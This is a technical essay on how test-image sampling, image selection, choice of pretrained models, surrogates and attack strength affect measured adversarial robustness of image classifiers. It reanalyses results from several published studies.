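When two models face the same images, they share much of the luck of the draw. A sample with many difficult photographs lowers both scores, so the difference between them usually changes less than either score does. To take advantage of this, the researcher counts the images on which the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number of images that survive the attack only for model A, and $c$ the number that survive only for model B. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

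$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 images, and 60 are classified correctly under attack only by A and 30 only by B. A's robust accuracy is 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.9 points, so the lead is clearly above zero. If both accuracies were near 50%, a researcher who treated the two results as independent samples would get an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points and conclude that the models might be equally robust.

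McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the models were equally robust, each of the 90 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would happen about 0.2% of the time.

A random sample of test images can be easier or harder for several networks at once. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*. They drew three random sets of 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the clean accuracy of three standard networks on each set.

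| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 71.8% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Set 2 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Set 3 | 71.8% | 76.3% | 74.6% |

All three networks did worst on set 2, by one or two points. ResNet-50's lead over DenseNet-121 stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 points. But a researcher who tested DenseNet-121 on set 1 and ResNet-50 on set 2 would have found a lead of only 0.2 points.

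Two published accuracies usually aren't enough to work out the paired interval. In the comparison by Reznik and colleagues, Swin-L withstood the attack on 623 of 1,000 images and ConvNeXt-L on 601, a lead of 2.2 points. The paired interval excludes zero only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 126 images, which can't be determined from these totals. Publishing the result for every image would let readers calculate the interval for any pair of models.

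A fixed subset of test images helps only with comparisons within the same study. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested all its CIFAR models on the same 2,500 images per dataset, a quarter of each test set. Because the paper used a lighter evaluation, its models would have an unfair advantage of about half a point in a comparison with leaderboard entries.

### How much random samples disagree

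Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) argue in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* that results can conflict even when researchers choose their images at random. They used five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). Their test images were the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (38% of the set) that all seven networks classified correctly, as in the study of wrong labels by some of the same researchers.

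They attacked every image on each of the seven networks with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a momentum version of FGSM, and checked whether the other six networks also misclassified the altered image. PGD and the momentum attack took 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 38/255. Then they drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, recorded how often the attack transferred from one network to another, and repeated this 10,000 times.

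The share of adversarial images that fooled a model varied by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws of test images. PGD images computed on ViT-B fooled ViT-L 38.7% of the time in the lowest draw and 51.2% in the highest.

However, this is about what ordinary sampling error predicts. The average for this pair of networks was 44.7%, so a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.57 points. In 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the highest value is typically about 3.85 standard errors above the mean and the lowest about as far below it. The expected range is therefore

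$$2 \times 3.85 \times 1.57 \approx 12.1 \text{ points}.$$

The range is large because the sampling was repeated many times, so it doesn't show that random samples are unusually unreliable. If two researchers each drew one sample of 1,000 images, their results would differ by more than about 4.4 points only 5% of the time, and the chance of a 12.5-point difference would be less than one in a million.

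Mixing easy and hard images does not add to the sampling error. The attack on each image either transfers or doesn't, so the standard error depends only on the overall success rate and the sample size.

Ozbulak and colleagues also tried filtering out extreme images. They divided the probability of the second most likely class by that of the most likely one, and removed the quarter of images with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest. For the same two transformers, the range shrank from 12.5 to 7.6 points. But filtering alone can't explain the smaller range, because the average transfer rate was still 42.0% and random draws of 1,000 from the remaining 9,511 images should span about 11 points.

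Some of their other ranges don't fit the formula either. Between 6.1% and 18.2% of Carlini–Wagner images transferred from ViT-L to AlexNet, a range of about 12 points, but the formula predicts about 8. The momentum attack on ResNet-50 had a range of 9.4 points, compared with a predicted 11 or so. The cause isn't clear, and may lie in how they drew or tabulated the samples. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the drop to 7.6 is weak evidence that filtering makes experiments more stable.

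### Images that are easy or hard to attack

The differences between individual images are real, though, and much larger than the sampling error. Ozbulak and colleagues compared the 10% of images with the lowest probability ratio, which the network classifies most confidently, with the 10% with the highest. These are the average transfer rates for PGD:

| Attack computed on | Tested on | Most confident 10% | All images | Least confident 10% |
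|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L | AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

For 9,615 of the 19,025 easy images, random noise or a change of contrast within the same budget of 38/255 was enough to make at least one network misclassify the image, without any attack. A researcher who picks clear, confidently classified photographs will therefore make the models look much more robust, even if the test uses thousands of images.

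Pestana and colleagues deliberately collected images that resist attacks. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all classified correctly. Only 15,554 of these were still classified correctly by all three networks under PGD with a budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 2.5/255), and nearly 400 of the 1,000 classes had no images left.

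On 5,000 of the selected images, ResNet-50 had 99.8% accuracy under this attack and DenseNet-121 had 100%. Those two figures tell us little, because the images were selected for surviving the attack on these networks. VGG-16 was not used in the selection, so its result is more informative. It classified 54.1% of the selected images correctly under PGD, compared with less than 1% of random ImageNet images. Images that are hard to attack on some networks therefore tend to be hard to attack on others, although the selected and random images also come from different sources.

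The selected images were also easier to defend. Pestana and colleagues tested two defences that process an image before classification. BaRT applies a random series of transformations such as blurring and compression, and ResUpNet tries to restore the brightness values. These are the accuracies under PGD at 0.01 on the selected images and on other images from their collection:

| Network | Defence | Selected images | Other images |
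|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BaRT | 93.9% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ResUpNet | 86.0% | 28.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | BaRT | 95.9% | 13.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResUpNet | 90.6% | 37.0% |

BaRT does better on the selected images and ResUpNet does better on the others, so the choice of images can reverse a ranking even when both defences are tested on the same images. The attack seems to have targeted the undefended networks, so these results don't show how either defence would perform against an adaptive attack.

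### Keeping only correctly classified images

Published evaluations usually use milder selection. Most commonly, they attack only the images that the model classifies correctly, so accuracy under attack is one minus the attack success rate. When comparing several models, researchers often keep only the images that every model classifies correctly, so that each model starts from 100% accuracy.

Robust accuracy on the images that every compared model classifies correctly can be far from robust accuracy on all images. Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 random images correctly, 50 of those 80 are in this shared set, and A still classifies 40 of the 50 correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 80% on the shared set. On all 100 images it is between 40% and 70%, depending on the 30 images that A gets right and some other model gets wrong. The true figure is probably towards the lower end,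 because images that one model misclassifies tend to be difficult for the others.

The shared set also depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding an old network such as AlexNet removes all the images that AlexNet gets wrong, which changes every other model's score. Two papers that both use "images classified correctly by all models" therefore test on different populations of images unless their models make the same errors.

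Leaving out misclassified images saves almost no computation, because those images don't need to be attacked. A researcher can attack the correctly classified images in a random sample, report robust accuracy over the whole sample, and add the robust accuracy on the shared set as a secondary result.

Filtering out extreme images also changes the population being measured. In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment, removing the quarters of images with the highest and lowest confidence lowered the average transfer rate of PGD from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 27.7% to 22.9%. For the Carlini–Wagner attack from ViT-L to AlexNet, the rate fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. Even if filtering made results from repeated samples more consistent, they would estimate the transfer rate for the filtered population rather than the original one.

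Selecting images can still be a good way to find failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ranked correctly classified images by how uncertain a classifier became when software corrupted them. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the highest uncertainty contained 67% of the failures that occurred when a camera photographed the images on a screen. Their failure rate was more than three times that of all the ranked images. Someone who wants failures to study should test these high-uncertainty images first, but shouldn't report their failure rate as the classifier's.

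### A costly defence tested on 512 images

Diffusion-based purification illustrates which errors a small random sample of test images can and can't cause. This defence uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds random noise to the incoming image, then removes it in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

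An attack on a diffusion-based purification defence has to go through every denoising step. For DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports 50 to 150 network evaluations per attack step, so it measured robust accuracy on a fixed random set of 512 images. To check this set, it compared the scores of adversarially trained models on the 512 images with their published scores on the full test sets. Most gaps were below 1.5 points. One ResNet-50 scored 31.06% on the 512 images and 29.22% on the full test set, a gap well within the sampling error of about four points either way.

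The check showed that the 512 images were reasonably representative, but it did not show that the attack on DiffPure was strong. The original evaluation approximated the gradients and found a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace how later evaluations lowered this figure. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, estimated 46.84%, and *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83%. Both used PGD with gradients through the full purification process, averaged over its random noise.

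With 512 images, the sampling interval around 70.64% runs from about 66.7% to 74.6%. The 24-point drop is six times the half-width of that interval, so an unlucky choice of images can't explain it. Running the original attack on all 10,000 test images would have given a more precise figure, but it would still have been far too high.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found more errors in the gradient code of earlier tests and changed the rule for counting an attack as successful. Because purification adds random noise, the same altered image can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Most earlier tests purified the final image once. Kassis and colleagues purified it several times and counted the attack as successful if any run led to an error, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

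Part of that fall comes from the new rule. If a classifier mislabels an altered image on 10% of runs, it has a 90% chance of labelling the image correctly on a single run but only a 35% chance of doing so on all of ten runs. The stricter rule is appropriate when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues call the single-run test statistically invalid, because one run can't show how often that image is mislabelled. That is true for one image, but averaging single runs over many random images gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy against an attacker with one try.

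*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced a setting with an even stronger attacker, who knows the random noise in advance. Liu and Wei report 16.8% robustness in this setting. This is close to the DiffBreak figure, but the two were measured under different threat models.

Gradient errors remain a problem for newer purifiers, which optimise the image directly. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found in *TARO* that differentiating improperly through this optimisation severely inflates measured robustness.

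Samples of 512 images are still common for these defences, and papers differ in how they report the uncertainty. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on one fixed set. That standard deviation reflects the randomness of the defence and the attack but not the choice of images, so it understates the uncertainty. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) used three sets of 512 and ran each experiment three times, which covers both sources of variation. *NADD* (2026) reports robust accuracy on 512 images and clean accuracy on the whole test set, so an attack success rate calculated from the two would mix different samples.

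*Keep It Real* (2025) tested one of its attacks on a diffusion defence with only 64 images, and the attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors. With a sample that small, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling interval of about 12 percentage points either way. The clean accuracy was 100% because the paper selected only images that had been classified correctly. The defence's purification is random, so some of those images could be misclassified on the next run even without an attack. Counting those errors as successes of the attack would overestimate its effect.

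## How the choice of pretrained models changes the result

Two downloaded models may differ in robustness because of their architectures, or because whoever trained them chose different training images, augmentation, training lengths or input sizes.

### What differs between two downloaded models

In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) compared publicly available backbones on many tasks. They called a precise like-for-like comparison infeasible because different pretraining methods used different datasets and architectures, and some developers had tuned their settings more than others.

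Some standard ImageNet models take input images of 224 by 224 pixels and others take 384 by 384. An attacker controls almost three times as many colour values in the larger image.

Different weights for the same architecture can also differ in robustness by several percentage points. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models that includes three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 from different sources. Their robust accuracies on 1,000 images were 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

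Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained one transformer, Swin-S, several times and added one technique after another:

| Technique added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment (random alterations of each training image) | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| Mixup (blends of two images and their labels) | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Label smoothing (slightly less certain training labels) | 76.9% | 55.4% |
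| A running average of the weights | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Most of these steps are too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 images, but Mixup added 5.2 points. ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network of the same size, reached 54.3% with all four techniques. That is 1.3 points below Swin-S with the same four techniques, but 5.6 points above the plain version of Swin-S.

### A transformer and a convolutional network of the same size

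In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) questioned earlier studies that had found transformers more robust. Those studies had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a transformer that had about 86 million and was trained differently. Bai and colleagues used DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, and trained both it and ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

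With a tiny budget of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 0.26/255), DeiT-S was ahead under AutoAttack, by 22.1% to 17.8%. At 4/255 both networks scored 0.0%. Bai and colleagues then trained both adversarially, with a single PGD step per image, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. These are the results under 100-step PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
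| ResNet-50 with its usual activation function, ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S with a transformer's training recipe | 66.5% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S with ResNet-50's training recipe | 59.9% | 31.9% |

An activation function transforms each intermediate value in a network. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it has a kink at zero, while GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is smooth. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 closed the robustness gap between it and DeiT-S, a transformer. Their accuracies were also almost equal under AutoAttack, at 35.51% for ResNet-50 and 35.50% for DeiT-S.

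The transformer leads by eight points, ties or trails by eight, depending on which two rows are compared. A researcher who downloads one model of each kind makes only one of these comparisons, and may not know which.

However, the two networks that tied in Bai and colleagues' experiment still had different optimisers and augmentation, because the transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable. The change that closed the gap is also arguably part of the architecture. The experiment does show that a convolutional network can reach the transformer's score without self-attention, which transformers use to relate image patches, but it covers only one pair of fairly small networks.

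Augmentation mattered more when the attacker could cover up to 10% of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when its training included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and 52.4% when RandAugment was added. But on corrupted or restyled photographs, DeiT-S stayed ahead of every version of ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues trained for the same number of passes over the data.

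### Later comparisons with the same recipe

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained ConvNeXt and Swin with the same recipe at three sizes. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 were close:

| Size | ConvNeXt (convolutional) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| About 48 million weights | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| About 84 million | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| About 188 million | 60.1% | 62.3% |

Swin leads at every size, but the leads are small for a test on 1,000 images. The three rows aren't independent confirmations, because all six models were tested on the same images. ViT-B, a plainer transformer with about 83 million weights and the same recipe, reached only 49.7%, 7.6 points below Swin-B. The gap between these two transformers is much larger than the gap between Swin and ConvNeXt at any size.

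ARES-Bench says in its introduction that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. Much of that impression comes from the ResNets, which Liu and colleagues trained for 95 passes instead of 300. Reznik and colleagues report exactly the same scores as ARES-Bench for the four models they compared, so the two papers probably tested the same weights, and their agreement isn't a replication.

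A shared training recipe can still favour some architectures. Liu and colleagues chose theirs through experiments on Swin-S, so it may suit Swin better than ConvNeXt. The alternative is to tune each architecture separately with the same number of trials, as Goldblum and colleagues did when they adapted backbones to new tasks. *RobustART* (2021), an earlier benchmark, used aligned training settings for all its architectures. According to Liu and colleagues, this left its models less robust than the best available ones.

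A researcher can also keep the architecture fixed and vary the training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) applied one method of adversarial training to 36 architectures and paired each resulting model with a standard model of the same architecture. The pairs show whether an effect of adversarial training appears in most architectures or only a few. The comparison among the 36 standard models is still uncontrolled, because their weights came from a public collection.

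### When nearly every model scores zero

Standard models show a floor effect at 4/255. The test is so hard that they score near zero, which hides any differences between them. If one model scores 0.2% on 1,000 images and another scores 0.5%, they differ by only three images.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, a large comparison of models, switching from its weaker attacks to AutoAttack lowered the mean robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The benchmark also combines robustness with other qualities in an overall ranking. Under AutoAttack, the few adversarially trained models scored so many standard deviations above the rest on robustness that they took the top five places in that ranking.

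A weaker attack spreads the scores out again, but it may favour models whose gradients are hard to use. A strong attack with a smaller budget also spreads them out and avoids much of that problem. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 models at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, after leaving out a family of models whose altered gradients prevented AutoAttack from running.

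Tests with perturbation budgets as small as 0.25/255 measure sensitivity more than any practical threat. If an attacker has to save the altered image as a file at the network's input size, a change of a quarter of a colour level rounds back to the original value. A ranking of models at 0.25/255 is still valid for that budget, but it may not hold at 4/255.

### Curves over several budgets

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget instead of one. For each image $i$, let $r_i$ be the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, with $r_i = 0$ if the model misclassifies the unaltered image. Then

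$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i > \varepsilon].$$

Liu and colleagues find each $r_i$ by binary search, halving the range of possible budgets after every attack. Narrowing a range of 16/255 down to a sixteenth of a colour level takes eight attacks per image. Attacking every image at three or four fixed budgets takes less compute and is often enough.

Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 images correctly but misclassifies all 80 once the perturbation reaches 3/255, while model B classifies 60 correctly and misclassifies all 60 once it reaches 6/255. At 2/255, A leads by 80% to 60%. At 4/255, B leads by 60% to 0%, and at 8/255 both score zero. A researcher who tested only one of these budgets would reach a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

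ARES-Bench includes a real example with two versions of ResNet-152. The first, trained with a budget of 4/255, has 72.4% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second, trained with a larger budget, has 67.0% and 41.0% on the same measures, but higher robust accuracy than the first at 8/255. Liu and colleagues give the second model's training budget as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. Training on larger perturbations seems to have lowered the model's accuracy at small budgets and slowed the decline in accuracy at large ones.

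The accuracy curves of standard models can also cross. Swin-B has 83.4% clean accuracy on the full validation set and ViT-L has 75.2%, but Swin-B's accuracy falls faster as the budget grows, and ViT-L is more accurate at larger budgets. For networks adversarially trained with the same budget, Liu and colleagues found that the ranking stayed much the same across test budgets. Testing at one budget may therefore be enough to compare such networks, but not models trained with different budgets or a mixture of standard and robust models.

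### Training data and model size

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted trends across 36 models, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, rather than comparing models in pairs. Attack success rate fell by 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for a tenfold increase in model size. But larger models also tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so each trend includes part of the other's effect.

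When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they obtained

$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}),$$

with the rate in per cent. The effect of ten times more data shrank from 3.2 points to 0.46, while the effect of model size barely changed.

Their list of models shows where the rest of the data effect came from. In that list, a tenfold increase in data goes with an increase of about 0.216 in the logarithm of model size, which makes the model about 1.6 times as large. The trend for data alone therefore includes

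$$0.46 + 12.53 \times 0.216 \approx 3.2 \text{ points},$$

of which 2.7 belong to model size.

The joint fit doesn't control for other differences between the models. The four models trained on all 22 billion images of one web collection are all SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions, and the four DINOv2 models were all trained on the same curated set of 142 million images. The 36 models therefore provide fewer than 36 independent comparisons of training data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, although these SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as many images. Data quality could explain this, as Zimmerli and colleagues suggest, but so could the training method.

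The models also became ImageNet classifiers in different ways. Many already had ImageNet classifiers, and only DINOv1, ViT-MAE and PaliGemma needed new classification heads. The CLIP models had no further training and chose the class whose name, in a short caption, best matched the image. Some of the differences between families may therefore come from the head.

The study's fitted trends don't cover worst-case changes within a small perturbation budget, because its attacks were masks, corruptions, style changes and similar alterations. Under AutoAttack, Liu and colleagues found little relation between size and robustness in standard models, but larger models did better when adversarially trained. Swin gained 6.7 points between its smallest and largest adversarially trained versions.

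### The surrogate in a transfer attack

A transfer attack requires another choice of model, because the attacker computes the adversarial images on a surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested how much the conclusions depend on the surrogate and the budget. They used 500 images that all the compared models classified correctly. Besides ten-step PGD, they ran attacks designed to transfer, of which OPS was the strongest. These are the shares of images that fooled three standard models:

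| Attack | Surrogate | Budget | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Standard ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| OPS | Standard ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| PGD | Adversarially trained Swin-B | 16/255 | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% |
| PGD | Standard ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| OPS | Standard ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |

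With the standard ResNet-50 as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PGD has an average transfer success rate of only 6.2%, compared with 71.9% for OPS. With the robust Swin-B as surrogate, plain PGD reaches about 78%, which is higher than OPS achieves with ResNet-50, so the choice of surrogate made about as much difference as the choice of attack.

The choice of surrogate also changed which target looked weakest. The standard Swin-B did slightly better than ConvNeXt-B under PGD from ResNet-50, but far worse than ConvNeXt-B under PGD from the robust Swin-B, possibly because it shares that surrogate's architecture. A shared architecture isn't always enough for an attack to transfer, however. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD images from a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and images from the robust model fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time.

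Lowering the budget to 4/255 reduced the average for OPS from 71.9% to 14.3%, although OPS still fooled the surrogate on 96.4% of images. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests at 16/255 can overstate transfer, because changes that large may damage the image for any classifier instead of exploiting a weakness the models share. This is plausible, but they didn't report results for the robust Swin-B surrogate against these standard models at 4/255, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage would remain. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control for damage to the image.

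Transfer between adversarially trained classifiers from Croce and colleagues' RobustBench collection was also low at 4/255, averaging 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS. The study's highest figure at this budget, an average of 80.4%, comes from attacks on purification defences. Those defences and the surrogate all used the same standard ResNet-50 as their classifier. Wang and colleagues point out that transfer was still weak for some surrogate purifiers, so the shared classifier can't be the whole explanation.

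In ARES-Bench, attacks transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than between similar architectures. If most of the surrogates (the models used to generate the attacks) are convolutional, the test will therefore tend to make transformers look more robust, even if the set includes some transformers.

### Whether rankings agree across attacks and benchmarks

For strongly robust models, even a weak attack can give the same ranking as a strong one. Liu and colleagues tested 19 adversarially trained models with FGSM, 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255. FGSM and AutoAttack ranked the same ten models highest, in the same order. PGD changed the position of only one of them, XCiT-L, whose reported accuracy was 57.1% under PGD and 55.7% under FGSM. PGD should be the stronger attack, so the PGD figure may be a misprint or come from a failed run.

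Lower in the list, the models are closer together and the attack matters more:

| Model | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 51.8% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-152, trained with the larger budget | 51.6% | 48.8% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-S | 51.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% |

Under FGSM, the four models are within half a point of each other, with Wide-ResNet-50 first. Under AutoAttack, the range grows to more than four points and Wide-ResNet-50 drops to last.

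Benchmarks of standard models disagree even on whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Goldblum and colleagues attacked their backbones on ImageNet with PGD at several budgets and found the transformers more vulnerable. In ARES-Bench, under AutoAttack, the plain vision transformers were the most resistant to larger changes. The two benchmarks used different attacks and partly different weights, and neither varied these separately, so we can't tell which difference caused the disagreement.

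Goldblum and colleagues also found that self-supervised backbones were more robust than supervised ones in every architecture for which they had both. ARES-Bench reports the same for MoCo v3, a self-supervised method. For MAE, another self-supervised method, its main text reports a loss of robustness but its appendix reports a gain. An architecture that improves robustness under one self-supervised method may reduce it under another.

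## Whether results carry over to other datasets and to full fine-tuning

Someone who has measured the robust accuracy of several models on ImageNet may want to predict their scores on another dataset, or only which model will do best there. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 45% on ImageNet. If they score 40% and 35% on a set of flower photographs, the ranking has carried over, but both scores have dropped by 10 points. If they score 48% and 49%, both scores are within 4 points of their ImageNet values, but B is now ahead. A researcher choosing a backbone needs only the ranking to carry over, while one who has promised a minimum robust accuracy needs the score to.

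### New photographs and new tasks

The best-known test of this question concerns clean accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the procedures behind the old ones. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs from a similar period and had paid workers check the labels. Models from a decade of research lost 11 to 14 percentage points on these photographs, but their order hardly changed. A straight line describes the relation well:

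$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

A model with 80% accuracy on the original images gets about 69% on the new ones, and a model with 70% gets about 57.5%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one percentage point, too small to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs are slightly harder, because they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest candidates.

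The models' original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, and models far apart in that range would change places only if their accuracies shifted by very different amounts. Models with similar accuracies did change places. The model that originally came first, with 82.9%, came third on the new images, and the one that originally came fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images.

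The ranking of models is less reliable when the task changes too. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained models often had higher clean accuracy than standard ones on twelve other classification tasks, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. On average, the robust models led by 5.2 points after head-only retraining and by 0.8 after full fine-tuning. However, the researchers chose the best robust model separately for each task, so no single robust model achieved all these results. The best perturbation budget for training was about ten times as large for CIFAR-10 as for most of the other tasks. The study didn't measure how well the transferred models resist attacks.

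*OODRobustBench* (2024) provides the broadest evidence on robust accuracy on changed images, having tested 706 robust models under 23 dataset shifts and six threat model shifts. Robust accuracy fell severely, but a model's robust accuracy on the original data predicted its robust accuracy on the changed data well, with a roughly linear relation between the two. This resembles the pattern for clean accuracy, but it concerns trained classifiers that keep their original classification heads.

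Retraining on the new data can also change robustness. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered the images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 without changing what they show. Standard networks trained on the altered versions had about the same clean accuracy as before, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks clearly changed. Two datasets can therefore be equally easy to classify but produce networks that differ in robustness.

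### Eight backbones with new heads

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested whether a ranking of backbones carries over to other datasets. They compared eight ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, one with ordinary supervision and seven with self-supervised methods (Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, MoCoV3, SimCLR, SwAV and VICReg). None had adversarial training. They attacked all eight on ImageNet, then trained new heads for nine smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 and sets of flowers, cars and aircraft, and attacked the models again on those.

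They used 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 universal perturbations, which each add the same change to every image. For each model, they averaged the accuracies under attack and reported the share of clean accuracy lost. On ImageNet, MoCoV3 lost the least, 46%, and SwAV the most, 57%. With new heads, the average loss across the nine datasets ranged from 51% for MoCoV3 to 60% for SwAV and the supervised model.

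Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. These are the correlations between the losses on ImageNet and on the smaller datasets:

| Attacks | Head-only retraining | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.93 | not given |
| Universal perturbations | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Image-specific attacks | 0.79 | 0.12 |

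Çağatan and colleagues conclude that head-only retraining reliably shows how robust a backbone will be on new tasks, and that full fine-tuning substantially changes its resistance to image-specific attacks.

Eight models are too few to establish either conclusion. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.93 is 0.65 to 0.99, so the association is probably real but could be much weaker. The interval is 0.19 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.79, and −0.64 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.12. These last two intervals overlap widely, so the apparent effect of full fine-tuning could be due to chance.

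The eight models may also not all be independent. Barlow Twins and VICReg have almost the same results under nearly every image-specific attack on ImageNet, for example 42.38% and 42.41% under one version of PGD and 18.11% each under one version of FGSM. Their results on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101 are nearly as close. Testing both therefore gives little more evidence that rankings carry over than testing one.

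### How the strength of the attacks affects the correlation

The averages combine attacks of very different strength. MoCoV3's accuracy on ImageNet is 74.6% on clean images, 73.7% under the TAP attack and 72.6% when a single pixel is changed, but about 1% under PGD at 1/255 and 0.02% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. One attack reduced all eight models to 0%, so no model classifies any image correctly under every attack. The ranking by average loss therefore comes largely from attacks that are too weak to break these models completely.

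A single attack with a small budget is easier to interpret. The study includes 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.25, evidently in colour levels, which makes it 0.25/255. This avoids the floor effect that makes standard models useless to compare at 4/255. These are the accuracies it left, in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 42.4 | 34.6 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 65.8 |
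| MoCoV3 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 18.4 | 79.4 | 63.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 42.4 | 34.8 | 19.7 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| BYOL | 39.6 | 29.2 | 14.4 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
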